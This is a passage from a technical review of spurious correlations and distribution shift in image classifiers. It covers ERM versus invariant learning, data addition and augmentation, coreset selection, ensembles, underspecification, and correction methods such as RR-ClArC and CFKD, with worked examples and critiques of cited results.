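| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO, with environments as groups | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings. ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on the four datasets for which the researchers list such averages. On PACS, which combines photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. The researchers suspect that ERM did better than these earlier results because they used a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning. Some of the earlier gains over ERM may therefore have come from weak ERM baselines. Almost all of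 IRM's one-point deficit comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where IRM reached 35.7% and ERM reached 41.2%. On the other six datasets, the two differ by about 0.2 points on average.

These averages are poor evidence about spurious features. In six of the seven datasets, the environments differ mainly in the images' appearance, such as their style or rotation, and probably not in the relation between image and label. Only the coloured digits dataset was designed so that this relation changes between environments. On that dataset, IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points, but only when the researchers tuned both methods on the test environment. IRM could learn to ignore colour, but the researchers could not identify the settings that achieved this using validation images from the training environments.

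ERM's 52.0% on the digits is an average over three tests, each with a different environment held out. In two of them, the held-out environment was one where colour usually matches the label, so the training data included the reversed environment. Colour then agreed with the label in only 45% or 50% of training images, which made shape the better predictor. Colour was a useful predictor during training only when the reversed environment was held out. A model that scored 75% twice and 10% once would average 53%, which is close to ERM's result.

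### Why ERM can match the specialised methods

To explain DomainBed's results, Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that ERM itself approaches an invariant model if the training environments differ enough. Earlier work had attributed the results to the small number of training environments, but Zheng and Teng object that this cannot explain why ERM sometimes does well with only a few.

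Their main theorem concerns E environments with noise-free labels. If α is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two environments, the share of environments in which a model is at least ε away from the correct labelling rule is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

$$1-\frac{\alpha+\ln 2}{\ln(E-1)}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2E}}$$

The bound falls as α rises, which Zheng and Teng interpret as a benefit of larger shifts. The theorem requires at least 2e^α + 1 environments, which means at least 16 when α = 2.

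This interpretation does not follow, because α is only an upper limit. Nearly identical environments satisfy the condition for any α that is not extremely small, including the largest value the theorem allows, ln((E − 1)/2). At that value, the first two terms cancel, and for 1,000 nearly identical environments the bound would imply, with 95% confidence, that the model is close to correct in at least 96% of them. The theorem as stated gives this guarantee whether or not the environments differ, so it cannot show that differences help.

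Zheng and Teng also ran experiments on artificial data, including a regression problem similar to the one with x₁ and x₂. The noise in the label has a variance of 1, and the noise in the spurious feature has a variance that changes between environments. This variance ranges from 1 to 3 in a dataset with three environments, and from 1 to 30 in a dataset with thirty. ERM on the pooled data gives the spurious feature a weight of 1/(1 + c̄), where c̄ is the average variance of that feature's noise. The weight is 0.33 for the first dataset and 0.06 for the second. ERM does better on the second because the spurious feature is noisier on average. Thirty environments that all had a variance of 15.5 would also give a weight of 0.06, even though the spurious feature would not shift between them.

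Their experiment with coloured digits has the same problem. They compared a pair of training environments where colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of images with a pair where it agrees in 90% and 50%, and reported that performance rises linearly with the degree of shift. The environments in the second pair differ more, but colour also agrees with the label less often on average, in 70% of images instead of 85%. Shape is right 75% of the time, so ERM should use colour with the first pair and shape with the second.

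Separating the two explanations requires other pairs of environments. If colour agrees with the label 70% of the time in both environments, there is no shift, but ERM should still use shape. If the agreement is 99% in one and 71% in the other, the shift is large, but the average is 85% and ERM should still use colour. The difference between environments does matter for IRM. Its penalty on the colour rule is about eight times as large for 99% and 71% as for 90% and 80%, and it is zero when both environments have 70% agreement.

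## Do more data, edited data and pretraining help?

The methods so far change how a model learns from a given dataset. Developers can also change the dataset, or start from a network already trained on other data.

### More data from the same source

For a fixed model, more data from the same source shrink only the sampling gap. But with more data, ERM may select a different model with a smaller shift gap.

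This happens on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained networks with ERM, giving both classes equal weight, on a random tenth of the images and on all of them. Average accuracy rose only from 96.7% to 98.0%, but worst-group accuracy rose from 62.2% to 81.2%. If the target contains only the worst group, the shift gap fell from about 35 points to 17. (This assumes that the averages weight each group by its share of the training data. Averages this high would be impossible on the unweighted test images.)

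The full Waterbirds set has 56 waterbirds on land, and a random tenth of it has about 6. A bird's shape predicts its label almost perfectly, so more counterexamples favour a model that uses shape. They do not help in the face example, where the hair rule is more accurate on the source.

### More data from new sources

Data from a new source can weaken a spurious correlation. Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs in which hair colour and expression agree 95% of the time, and adds 1,000 in which the two are independent. Hair colour then agrees with the label in 72.5% of the combined set, so ERM selects the expression rule, which is right 90% of the time.

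*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compares adding demonstrations in the same environments with adding new environments. Robots learned to pour water and to place a computer mouse on its pad by imitating human demonstrations. The researchers collected 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, trained on various subsets, and tested the robots in eight new environments. Using all the demonstrations from each environment instead of half made almost no difference. Adding environments kept improving performance, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. The study did not isolate a spurious feature, so some of the benefit may come from other kinds of variety.

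Adding data from a new source can also create a correlation that neither source contains on its own. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, with and without data from a second. They tested all the networks on both hospitals and recorded accuracy on the worst of four groups, the sick and the healthy patients at each hospital. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though half of the test groups came from that hospital. When they kept the size of the training set constant, it lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons.

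They attribute this to the same confounding that Zech and colleagues had found. Disease rates differ between hospitals, so the hospital predicts the disease in the combined data. For example, an image from the MIMIC dataset is five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from the NIH. In 37 of the 47 cases with a decline, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the others. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

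The effect depended on the disease. Worst-group accuracy almost always improved for an enlarged heart, which is easier to detect, but often fell for pneumonia. Deleting images to equalise the disease rates helped in some cases but not in others. The networks' median worst-group accuracy was already low, at 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, which means that many of these comparisons are between two models that are too inaccurate to use.

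Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the same trade-off between the benefit of a larger dataset and the harm from distribution shift. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that, in intensive-care data, the amount of data a source had on a group of patients did not predict whether adding those data would help that group.

### Merged robot datasets

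Robotics has the same problem on a larger scale. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many datasets. Each dataset has little variety, and the datasets barely overlap. To reproduce the problem, the team fine-tuned π0, a robot-control model, on recordings of one instruction from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first.

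They also derive how strong the correlation is when two equally large datasets share neither tasks nor viewpoints, and the two factors are independent within each dataset. The normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint, which runs from 0 to 1, is

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of task and viewpoint in each dataset. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and Ī is 1/3.

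Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within datasets weakens the shortcut, which is true only in a limited sense. The viewpoint still identifies the dataset, so the mutual information before normalisation is one bit with either more or less variety. With more variety, however, the viewpoint narrows eight possible tasks to four, rather than two to one, so the robot also has to use the instruction. To remove the correlation completely, developers would have to film the tasks of both datasets from the same viewpoints.

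### Editing the irrelevant feature

Developers who cannot collect new data can alter the data they have, which is called augmentation. They might put each animal on a random background or randomly recolour the hair in each photograph. In the face example, random recolouring makes hair colour agree with the label half the time, so the hair rule's training error rises from 5% to 50% and ERM selects the expression rule. The edit reduces the shift gap by making the source more like the target, but it adds little new information about expressions because the faces are the same.

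If the developer recolours only a fraction r of the photographs, hair agrees with the label in a fraction 0.95 − 0.45r of all the photographs. The expression rule has the lower training error once r exceeds one ninth, but a model that can use both features will still give some weight to hair until r reaches 1.

Augmentation works only if the developer knows which feature is irrelevant and can change all of it. If the software recolours the hair but not the eyebrows, eyebrow colour still matches the label 95% of the time. The edit must also leave the core feature intact and create no new clue. Suppose the developer edits only matching faces, to produce more mismatching ones, and the software leaves a faint outline around the hair. A network can then learn that dark hair means "happy" without an outline and "sad" with one. Editing every photograph, including those that keep their original colour,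 avoids this.

In the controlled test by Arjovsky and colleagues, removing colour from the digits raised ERM's test accuracy from 17.1% to 73.0%. This is a best case, because a developer can remove colour from a digit without changing its shape. Xing and colleagues report that carefully chosen augmentations also reduced π0's use of shortcuts, in simulation and on real robots.

### Counterfactual editing

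A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an example and gives the result the label that now fits. The label stays the same if the feature is irrelevant, as in augmentation, and flips if it is the core feature. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) applied the second kind of edit to text by asking people to revise a document until a different label fitted, while changing as little else as possible. For example, an editor could turn "a thrilling film set in space" into "a dull film set in space". If most reviews of space films in the dataset are positive, the edited copies break the link between space and positive labels.

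We can take 1,000 correctly labelled photographs from the face example and add a copy of each with the opposite expression and label. For example, the 475 happy faces with dark hair produce 475 sad faces with dark hair. Each of the four groups then has exactly 500 faces, so hair colour no longer predicts the label.

The editor only had to know what makes a face happy or sad, not that hair colour was the problem. That is much easier than identifying a spurious feature nobody expects. But editors may change only part of the core feature. If they alter the mouth and leave the eyes, each pair of eyes appears once with "happy" and once with "sad", and the model learns to ignore the eyes. Editing by hand is also expensive, though methods such as CFKD generate counterfactual images automatically.

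People can instead mark the irrelevant parts of an input without changing it. Training then penalises the model if small changes in those parts would change its output. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, point out that this sensitivity can be low for one image and high for a nearly identical one. Their method therefore penalises the highest sensitivity it can find among slightly altered versions of the marked parts. They report that it improves accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points over earlier methods of this kind, and that marking 20% of the training examples can be enough.

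Like augmentation, this method depends on someone knowing which features are irrelevant. It also works only if the irrelevant feature is in a separate part of the input from the relevant ones. In the coloured digits, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so marking those pixels as irrelevant would make the network ignore both.

### Selecting a subset

Training on a small selected subset of a dataset, called a coreset, usually enlarges the sampling gap. It can still help if the spurious correlation is weaker in the selected examples, because selection changes the source distribution.

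Many selection methods rank examples by difficulty. One common score, EL2N, is the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. If a network relies on the background, waterbirds on land get high scores, so choosing the highest-scoring examples should produce a less biased subset. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* tested this on ten datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy on six of them for networks trained on 40% of the data.

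| Dataset | Random | Most difficult | Easiest | Random, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

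The most difficult examples beat a random selection on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and lost on three. The three losses were large and included both text datasets. Without group labels, a developer would not know which result to expect.

Difficult examples can have a weaker spurious correlation and still make poor training data, since some are wrongly labelled or highly unusual. The study separated the two effects by fixing the number of examples from each group. In small subsets of Waterbirds, the most difficult examples in each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than random ones. *Mind the Tail* (2026) found the same on Waterbirds. Increasing the share of minority groups in a random selection raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%. With the same number from each group, the easiest examples gave 64.0%, but the most difficult cancelled the gain, giving 52.2%.

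### Two difficulty scores instead of one

Fazla and Hashemi argue that a single score mixes two things, how well the spurious feature predicts an example's label and how hard the core feature is to recognise. Their method estimates them separately, without group labels:

1. Train a first network and, after each pass through the data, give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. This pushes the network towards the spurious feature. Its average loss on an example over the course of training is the spurious score.
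2. Freeze the first network and train a second one, adding the logarithms of the first network's probabilities to its outputs. Its average loss on an example is the core score.
3. Select examples with a high spurious score, which probably belong to minority groups.
4. Fill the remaining places from the other examples. For small subsets, draw from the full range of core scores. For larger ones, take those with the lowest core scores.

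The second step works because the second network has little to learn from examples that the first one already gets right. If the first network gives the correct label a probability of 95% on matching faces and 5% on mismatching ones, the second starts with a loss of 0.05 on the matching faces and 3.0 on the mismatching ones. It can reduce the larger loss only by learning something other than hair colour.

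The next table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM on all the data and on three kinds of 10% subset.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Group-balanced 10% | Fazla and Hashemi's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B (cars on edited backgrounds) | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

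The selected tenth beat the full dataset every time. It also matched or beat the group-balanced subset on all but Waterbirds, where it was less than a point behind. (The paper's text gives the gain on Waterbirds as both 10.44 and 11.33 points, but the tables imply 10.76.) Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

The method needs the full dataset, so these results do not mean that a developer could have collected only a tenth of the data. It trains two networks on all the data to find the useful examples, and the data must contain enough of them. About 5% of Waterbirds images are in minority groups, so a selected 10% subset can include all of them and an equal number of other images. A random 10% would include only about a tenth of the minority-group images.

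### Pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before fine-tuning it on the task. If the network can already recognise the shapes of birds, it only has to learn from a small sample how to use them. Pretraining can reduce the sampling gap in this way, and it can also reduce the shift gap, because the spurious feature is no longer so much easier to learn than the relevant ones. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, for example, a stronger pretrained network raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 97%.

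But the pretraining data contain correlations of their own, and fine-tuning can add others. The networks in the coreset study were all pretrained, but they scored only 58.2% on the worst group when trained on a random 40% of Waterbirds. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, also encodes backgrounds. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images that CLIP represents as similar mainly because they share a background, even though the birds look different. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

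Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit of pretraining. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.3%, but lowered its average accuracy on five test sets with shifted distributions from 58.1% to 53.8%. The gap grew from about 10 points to 27. Accuracy rose by 9 points on one of the five, the new ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, and fell on the other four, which differ more from ImageNet. These figures don't measure how much of the loss came from spurious features.

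More recent models can still learn to resist spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that process images and text, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples with spurious correlations, then tested them on other kinds of spurious correlation. The more kinds the fine-tuning data contained, the better both models did on the unseen kinds, but the worse they did on ordinary examples. The researchers suspect that some of the models' original accuracy on ordinary examples came from shortcuts.

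### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several models, for example by averaging their scores. Lin and colleagues explain why this can help even if every model relies on spurious features. Suppose that in the training data, cows stand on grass and have spotted fur, camels stand on sand and have brown fur, and dogs are indoors and have black fur. One model uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. Both models then receive an image of a brown dog on grass.

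| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of the two models is right even though each model is wrong, because both use the core feature in the same way but make different mistakes due to the spurious ones. Averaging uses more spurious features so that each has less influence, whereas invariant learning uses fewer.

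A simple model of the process has three classes and gives each feature one vote. Each network uses two core features, which always vote for the correct class, and three spurious ones. In the target distribution, each spurious feature independently loses its link to the label with probability p and then votes for a random class. If ties go either way equally often, a single network has an error of 5p³/27. (The paper prints p³/9, which does not match its own treatment of ties in the ensemble.) An ensemble of two networks with no features in common has an error of

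$$\frac{2p^5}{81}+\frac{17p^6}{729}$$

At p = 0.9, the error falls from 13.5% to 2.7%.

Ensembling gave a smaller gain in an experiment with ten classes of digits and 32 coloured patches as spurious features. At p = 0.7, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. At p = 0.9, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 29.3%. With only one coloured patch, ensembling hardly helped, because both networks had learned the same spurious feature.

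Averaging can also repair some of the damage from fine-tuning. WiSE-FT averages the parameters of the original and fine-tuned CLIP models. The averaged model reached 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 63.0% on the shifted sets, better than either model alone, and correctly classified many images that both had misclassified. But the fine-tuned model was overconfident on shifted images, which gave it too much influence on the averaged model. Lin and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by fine-tuning with less extreme labels and mixtures of training images, which raised average accuracy on the shifted sets to 64.9%.

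An ensemble can do worse than its better member if the other has learned few core features. The calculation also assumes that spurious correlations fail independently, but in hospital data the scanner, image markers and type of patient can all change together. If all the spurious features in the three-class model switch to the same random class at once, they outweigh the core features three to two in a single network and six to four in the ensemble. At p = 0.9, both then have 60% error. With only two classes, as in the face example, two models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer, so averaging their scores cannot correct them.

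## How can the failure be detected when the validation data share the flaw?

Developers usually check a model on held-out data, examples they set aside at random before training. If these examples come from the same flawed source as the training set, the model can get a near-perfect score by relying on a spurious feature, and developers then have no reason to look for a remedy.

### What a random split measures

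Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs of faces in which hair colour matches expression 95% of the time, and sets aside 200 at random. Hair colour also matches expression in about 95% of those 200. The model's average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its source risk, because they come from the source and played no part in training. By Hoeffding's inequality for a single model, the held-out error is, with 95% confidence, within

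$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\cdot 200}}\approx 0.096$$

of the source risk. With 10,000 held-out photographs, the margin shrinks to 1.4 percentage points.

Held-out data from the source can therefore reveal a sampling gap but not a shift gap. A developer who picks the model with the best validation score will choose the hair rule, because it is right 95% of the time on the source, compared with 90% for the expression rule.

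### A medical case

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) reproduced this problem with real breast scans. They trained networks to detect whether a slice of a magnetic resonance image contains a tumour. In one experiment, all tumour slices in the training and validation sets came from scanners with a field strength of 1.5 tesla, and all tumour-free slices came from 3-tesla scanners. Other experiments linked tumours to ethnicity, menopause status, type of surgery, or whether the researchers had flipped the image vertically. The test set contained slices from 150 randomly chosen patients and did not have the artificial link.

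| Feature linked to the label | ResNet-50, validation accuracy | ResNet-50, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split, 400 training patients) | 75% | 77% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause status | 85% | 71% |
| Field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Vertical flip | 100% | 52% |

A Vision Transformer, another type of image network, did about as badly for the last two features, with test accuracies of 55% and 52%. The team repeated both experiments ten times with different patients. Validation accuracy reached about 100% within the first few passes through the data every time, while test accuracy stayed at about 50%.

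A lack of data does not explain the drop. The field-strength experiment had 9,562 training images, but a network trained on a random split with only 6,490 images had a test accuracy of 77%.

Won and colleagues say that people cannot tell the 1.5-tesla images from the 3-tesla ones by eye, so looking through the data would not have revealed the flaw. The validation score could have been a warning, since 99% is implausibly good for a task on which a random split gives 75%. But a developer usually has no score from unflawed data to compare it with, and could easily mistake the 85% in the ethnicity experiment for progress. These cases are extreme because the training data contained no counterexamples, while real datasets usually contain a few.

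### Underspecification

Held-out accuracy can also fail to distinguish a good model from a bad one when both fit the source equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar held-out performance. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary factors, such as the random initial weights.

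Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak 6% of the population is infected in the first and 30% in the second.

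Neural networks behave similarly. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger pretrained network. They tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet images, on distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between copies.

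| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions varied more on some skin types than overall, although sampling noise could explain most of that variation.

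Unlike these tests, an experiment with the language model BERT isolates a spurious feature. The team trained 100 versions to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and every version had a held-out accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. They also used a special test set whose sentences contained enough information to find the answer without assuming that some professions are male and others female. On this set, the correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on the stereotype much more than others.

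D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the spurious feature improves accuracy on the source data. The hair example is structural, because the hair rule is more accurate than the expression rule on the source data. The field-strength experiment probably is too, since the networks could not get close to 99% from the tumours alone. Retraining with a new random seed would reproduce a structural failure. Cow recognition can instead be underspecified if shape and background both fit the training photographs perfectly. Some retrained copies may then rely more on the background than others.

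They recommend stress tests, which check for a specific behaviour that ordinary held-out accuracy does not measure. In the face example, a developer could

- calculate accuracy separately for each combination of label and hair colour;
- test the model on photographs from another source;
- recolour the hair in each photograph and count how often the model's answer changes.

The hair rule would fail all three tests if the other source did not share the link. But the developer has to suspect hair colour to run the first or third, and needs new labelled data to run the second.

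### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

Source accuracy can be a good guide to target accuracy. Recht's team found that the ranking of ImageNet models hardly changed on newly collected test images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, reported a nearly linear relation between source and target accuracy, on a suitably transformed scale, for many models and kinds of shift. They also found exceptions, including a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. In 2022, Teney and colleagues described real datasets on which the relation was sometimes negative.

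BiT is about 10 points better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 26 points better on ObjectNet, so source accuracy identifies the better type of network. It is much less useful for choosing among copies of the same network. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two datasets was 0.22 for ResNet-50 copies, with a 95% interval that includes zero, and 0.47 for BiT copies. For 1,000 genetic models that predict eye pressure, the rank correlation between performance on British and non-British people was only 0.14.

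A positive relation is plausible when the models differ mainly in how well they recognise core features, because better recognition helps on both distributions. The relation can reverse when the models differ in how much they use a spurious feature, as the hair and expression rules do. It also reversed on the coloured digits, where ERM beat invariant risk minimisation in the training environments but did far worse in the test environment. A developer therefore cannot rely on the positive relation without knowing whether the models differ in their use of a spurious feature, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

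### Unlabelled data from the target

Developers can often get examples from the target without labels, such as scans from the hospital that plans to use the model. These examples reveal the distribution of inputs, P_T(x), but the target risk of a model f also depends on the labels. With the 0–1 loss it is

$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_T}\big[P_T(y\neq f(x)\mid x)\big]$$

Without labels, nothing restricts the probability inside the brackets. The risk of f is 0% if the true label of every target example equals f(x) and 100% if it always differs, but the unlabelled data are the same in both cases. They therefore cannot determine the risk without an assumption about how inputs relate to labels.

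One such assumption is pure covariate shift. If it holds and every kind of target example also occurs in the source, the developer can estimate target risk by importance weighting. But the assumption fails if, for example, the new hospital defines the disease differently, which the unlabelled scans would not show.

Comparing two models' predictions can give a warning without any such assumption. When the models disagree on an example, at least one is wrong, so their average error is at least half their rate of disagreement. In the face example, if the expression rule errs equally often in every group, the hair and expression rules disagree on 14% of source photographs and 50% of target photographs. Their average target error is therefore at least 25% (it is actually 30%), but the disagreement doesn't show which rule errs more.

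The copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet images from the classes that also occur in ObjectNet, and on 50.9% of ObjectNet images. Their average error on ObjectNet must therefore be at least 25.5%, and it was 74.1%. A low rate of disagreement does not show that the models are accurate, because two models that rely on the same spurious feature can make the same mistakes.

A few labelled examples from the target are much more informative. In a random sample of 20, a model whose true error is 5% has less than a 2% chance of making four or more mistakes, while the hair rule, with a target error of 50%, makes that many in 99.9% of samples. A sample of this size is enough to detect a large failure, but not to choose between similar models.

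### A test with very few counterexamples

Many studies of spurious features tune their methods on validation data with plenty of minority examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used five image datasets to test what happens when the validation data share the flaw and contain almost no minority examples.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature |
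|---|---|---|
| Squares | Bright or dark square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without cancer | Colour tint, which depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | Early or later stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets each had 800 training and 200 validation images and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images, so each of the two minority groups had 8 training and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values of the spurious feature, while 98% of the other class had the same value, so there was only one minority group. Follicles is a real dataset of 1,507 images, and the researchers left its natural correlation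 unchanged.

They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM on each version and kept the network with the highest validation accuracy. On symmetric Squares, this network scored 100% in training, 97.5% in validation and 51.1% on a test set with groups of equal size. Its accuracy on the worst test group was 1.8%. Across all nine dataset versions, validation accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.0%, while average group accuracy on the test data ranged from 51.1% to 76.2%.

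The validation data contained evidence of the failure. The network's accuracy was 97.5%, or five mistakes in 200 images. Its average group accuracy on the same images was 49.7%, which implies that four of those mistakes were the four minority images. A developer with group labels would have seen that the network got every counterexample wrong, but without them the five mistakes would have looked like ordinary errors.

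### RR-ClArC and CFKD

The study compared five ways of correcting the trained networks. Two were group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss, and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on balanced data. The other three used techniques developed to explain a network's decisions.

RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation) penalises a network for reacting to the spurious feature. At a chosen layer, the network represents each image as a list of numbers a, called activations. The developer takes images from a single class, so that the label does not vary, and estimates the direction in which the activations change with the spurious feature q:

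$$v=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)}$$

If q has two values, v is the difference between the average activations of images with and without the feature. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a[m\cdot f(a)]\cdot v\big)^2$$

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, f(a) contains the network's outputs for each class, m assigns weights to the classes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if a small step along v leaves the weighted output unchanged. Unlike a penalty on marked pixels, this one can in principle separate features that occupy the same pixels, provided that the network represents them in different directions.

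P-ClArC, a simpler related method, adds a layer that gives every image's activations the same component along v. This removes the spurious feature, but it also removes part of the core feature if the two features' directions overlap.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds edited images to the training data instead. It has four steps:

1. An image generator changes each image as little as possible until the network's prediction flips.
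2. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the correct label has changed as well.
3. If it has not, the edited image joins the training set with its original label. The method discards the other edited images.
4. The network trains on the enlarged set.

Suppose a network relies on hair colour and receives a sad face with light hair. The generator may darken the hair until the network predicts "happy". The teacher still labels the face sad, so the edited image becomes a new example of a sad face with dark hair, one of the minority groups. People don't have to know in advance that hair colour is the problem. They can discover it by comparing the images before and after editing. CFKD can also create examples of a group that is missing from the training data.

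### Results

The table gives average group accuracy on the test data. The methods that need group labels received the correct ones.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
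| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
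| Mean | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

CFKD was best on six of the nine versions. On symmetric Squares, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%, while RR-ClArC reached 53.6%, group DRO 50.3% and DFR 4.8%.

On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD gained nothing on average, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The edited images looked plausible to them, but judging whether an edited piece of tissue still shows cancer takes medical expertise. (Their text describes CFKD's average as the lowest on this dataset, but RR-ClArC's was slightly lower.)

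### How fair was the comparison?

CFKD had an important advantage over the other methods because it received information from balanced data. To avoid employing human experts, the researchers used a second network as the teacher and trained it on a version of the data with groups of equal size. The teacher's judgements also determined when CFKD stopped training, whereas the other methods had to rely on the few minority images in the validation set. A developer with enough balanced data to train such a teacher could use the teacher as the final model.

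With a human teacher, CFKD would not need balanced data, but an expert would have to judge many edited images. The researchers generated four for every training and validation image, so a dataset of 1,000 images would require 4,000 judgments. The results are therefore most relevant to tasks where people can label edited images quickly and reliably.

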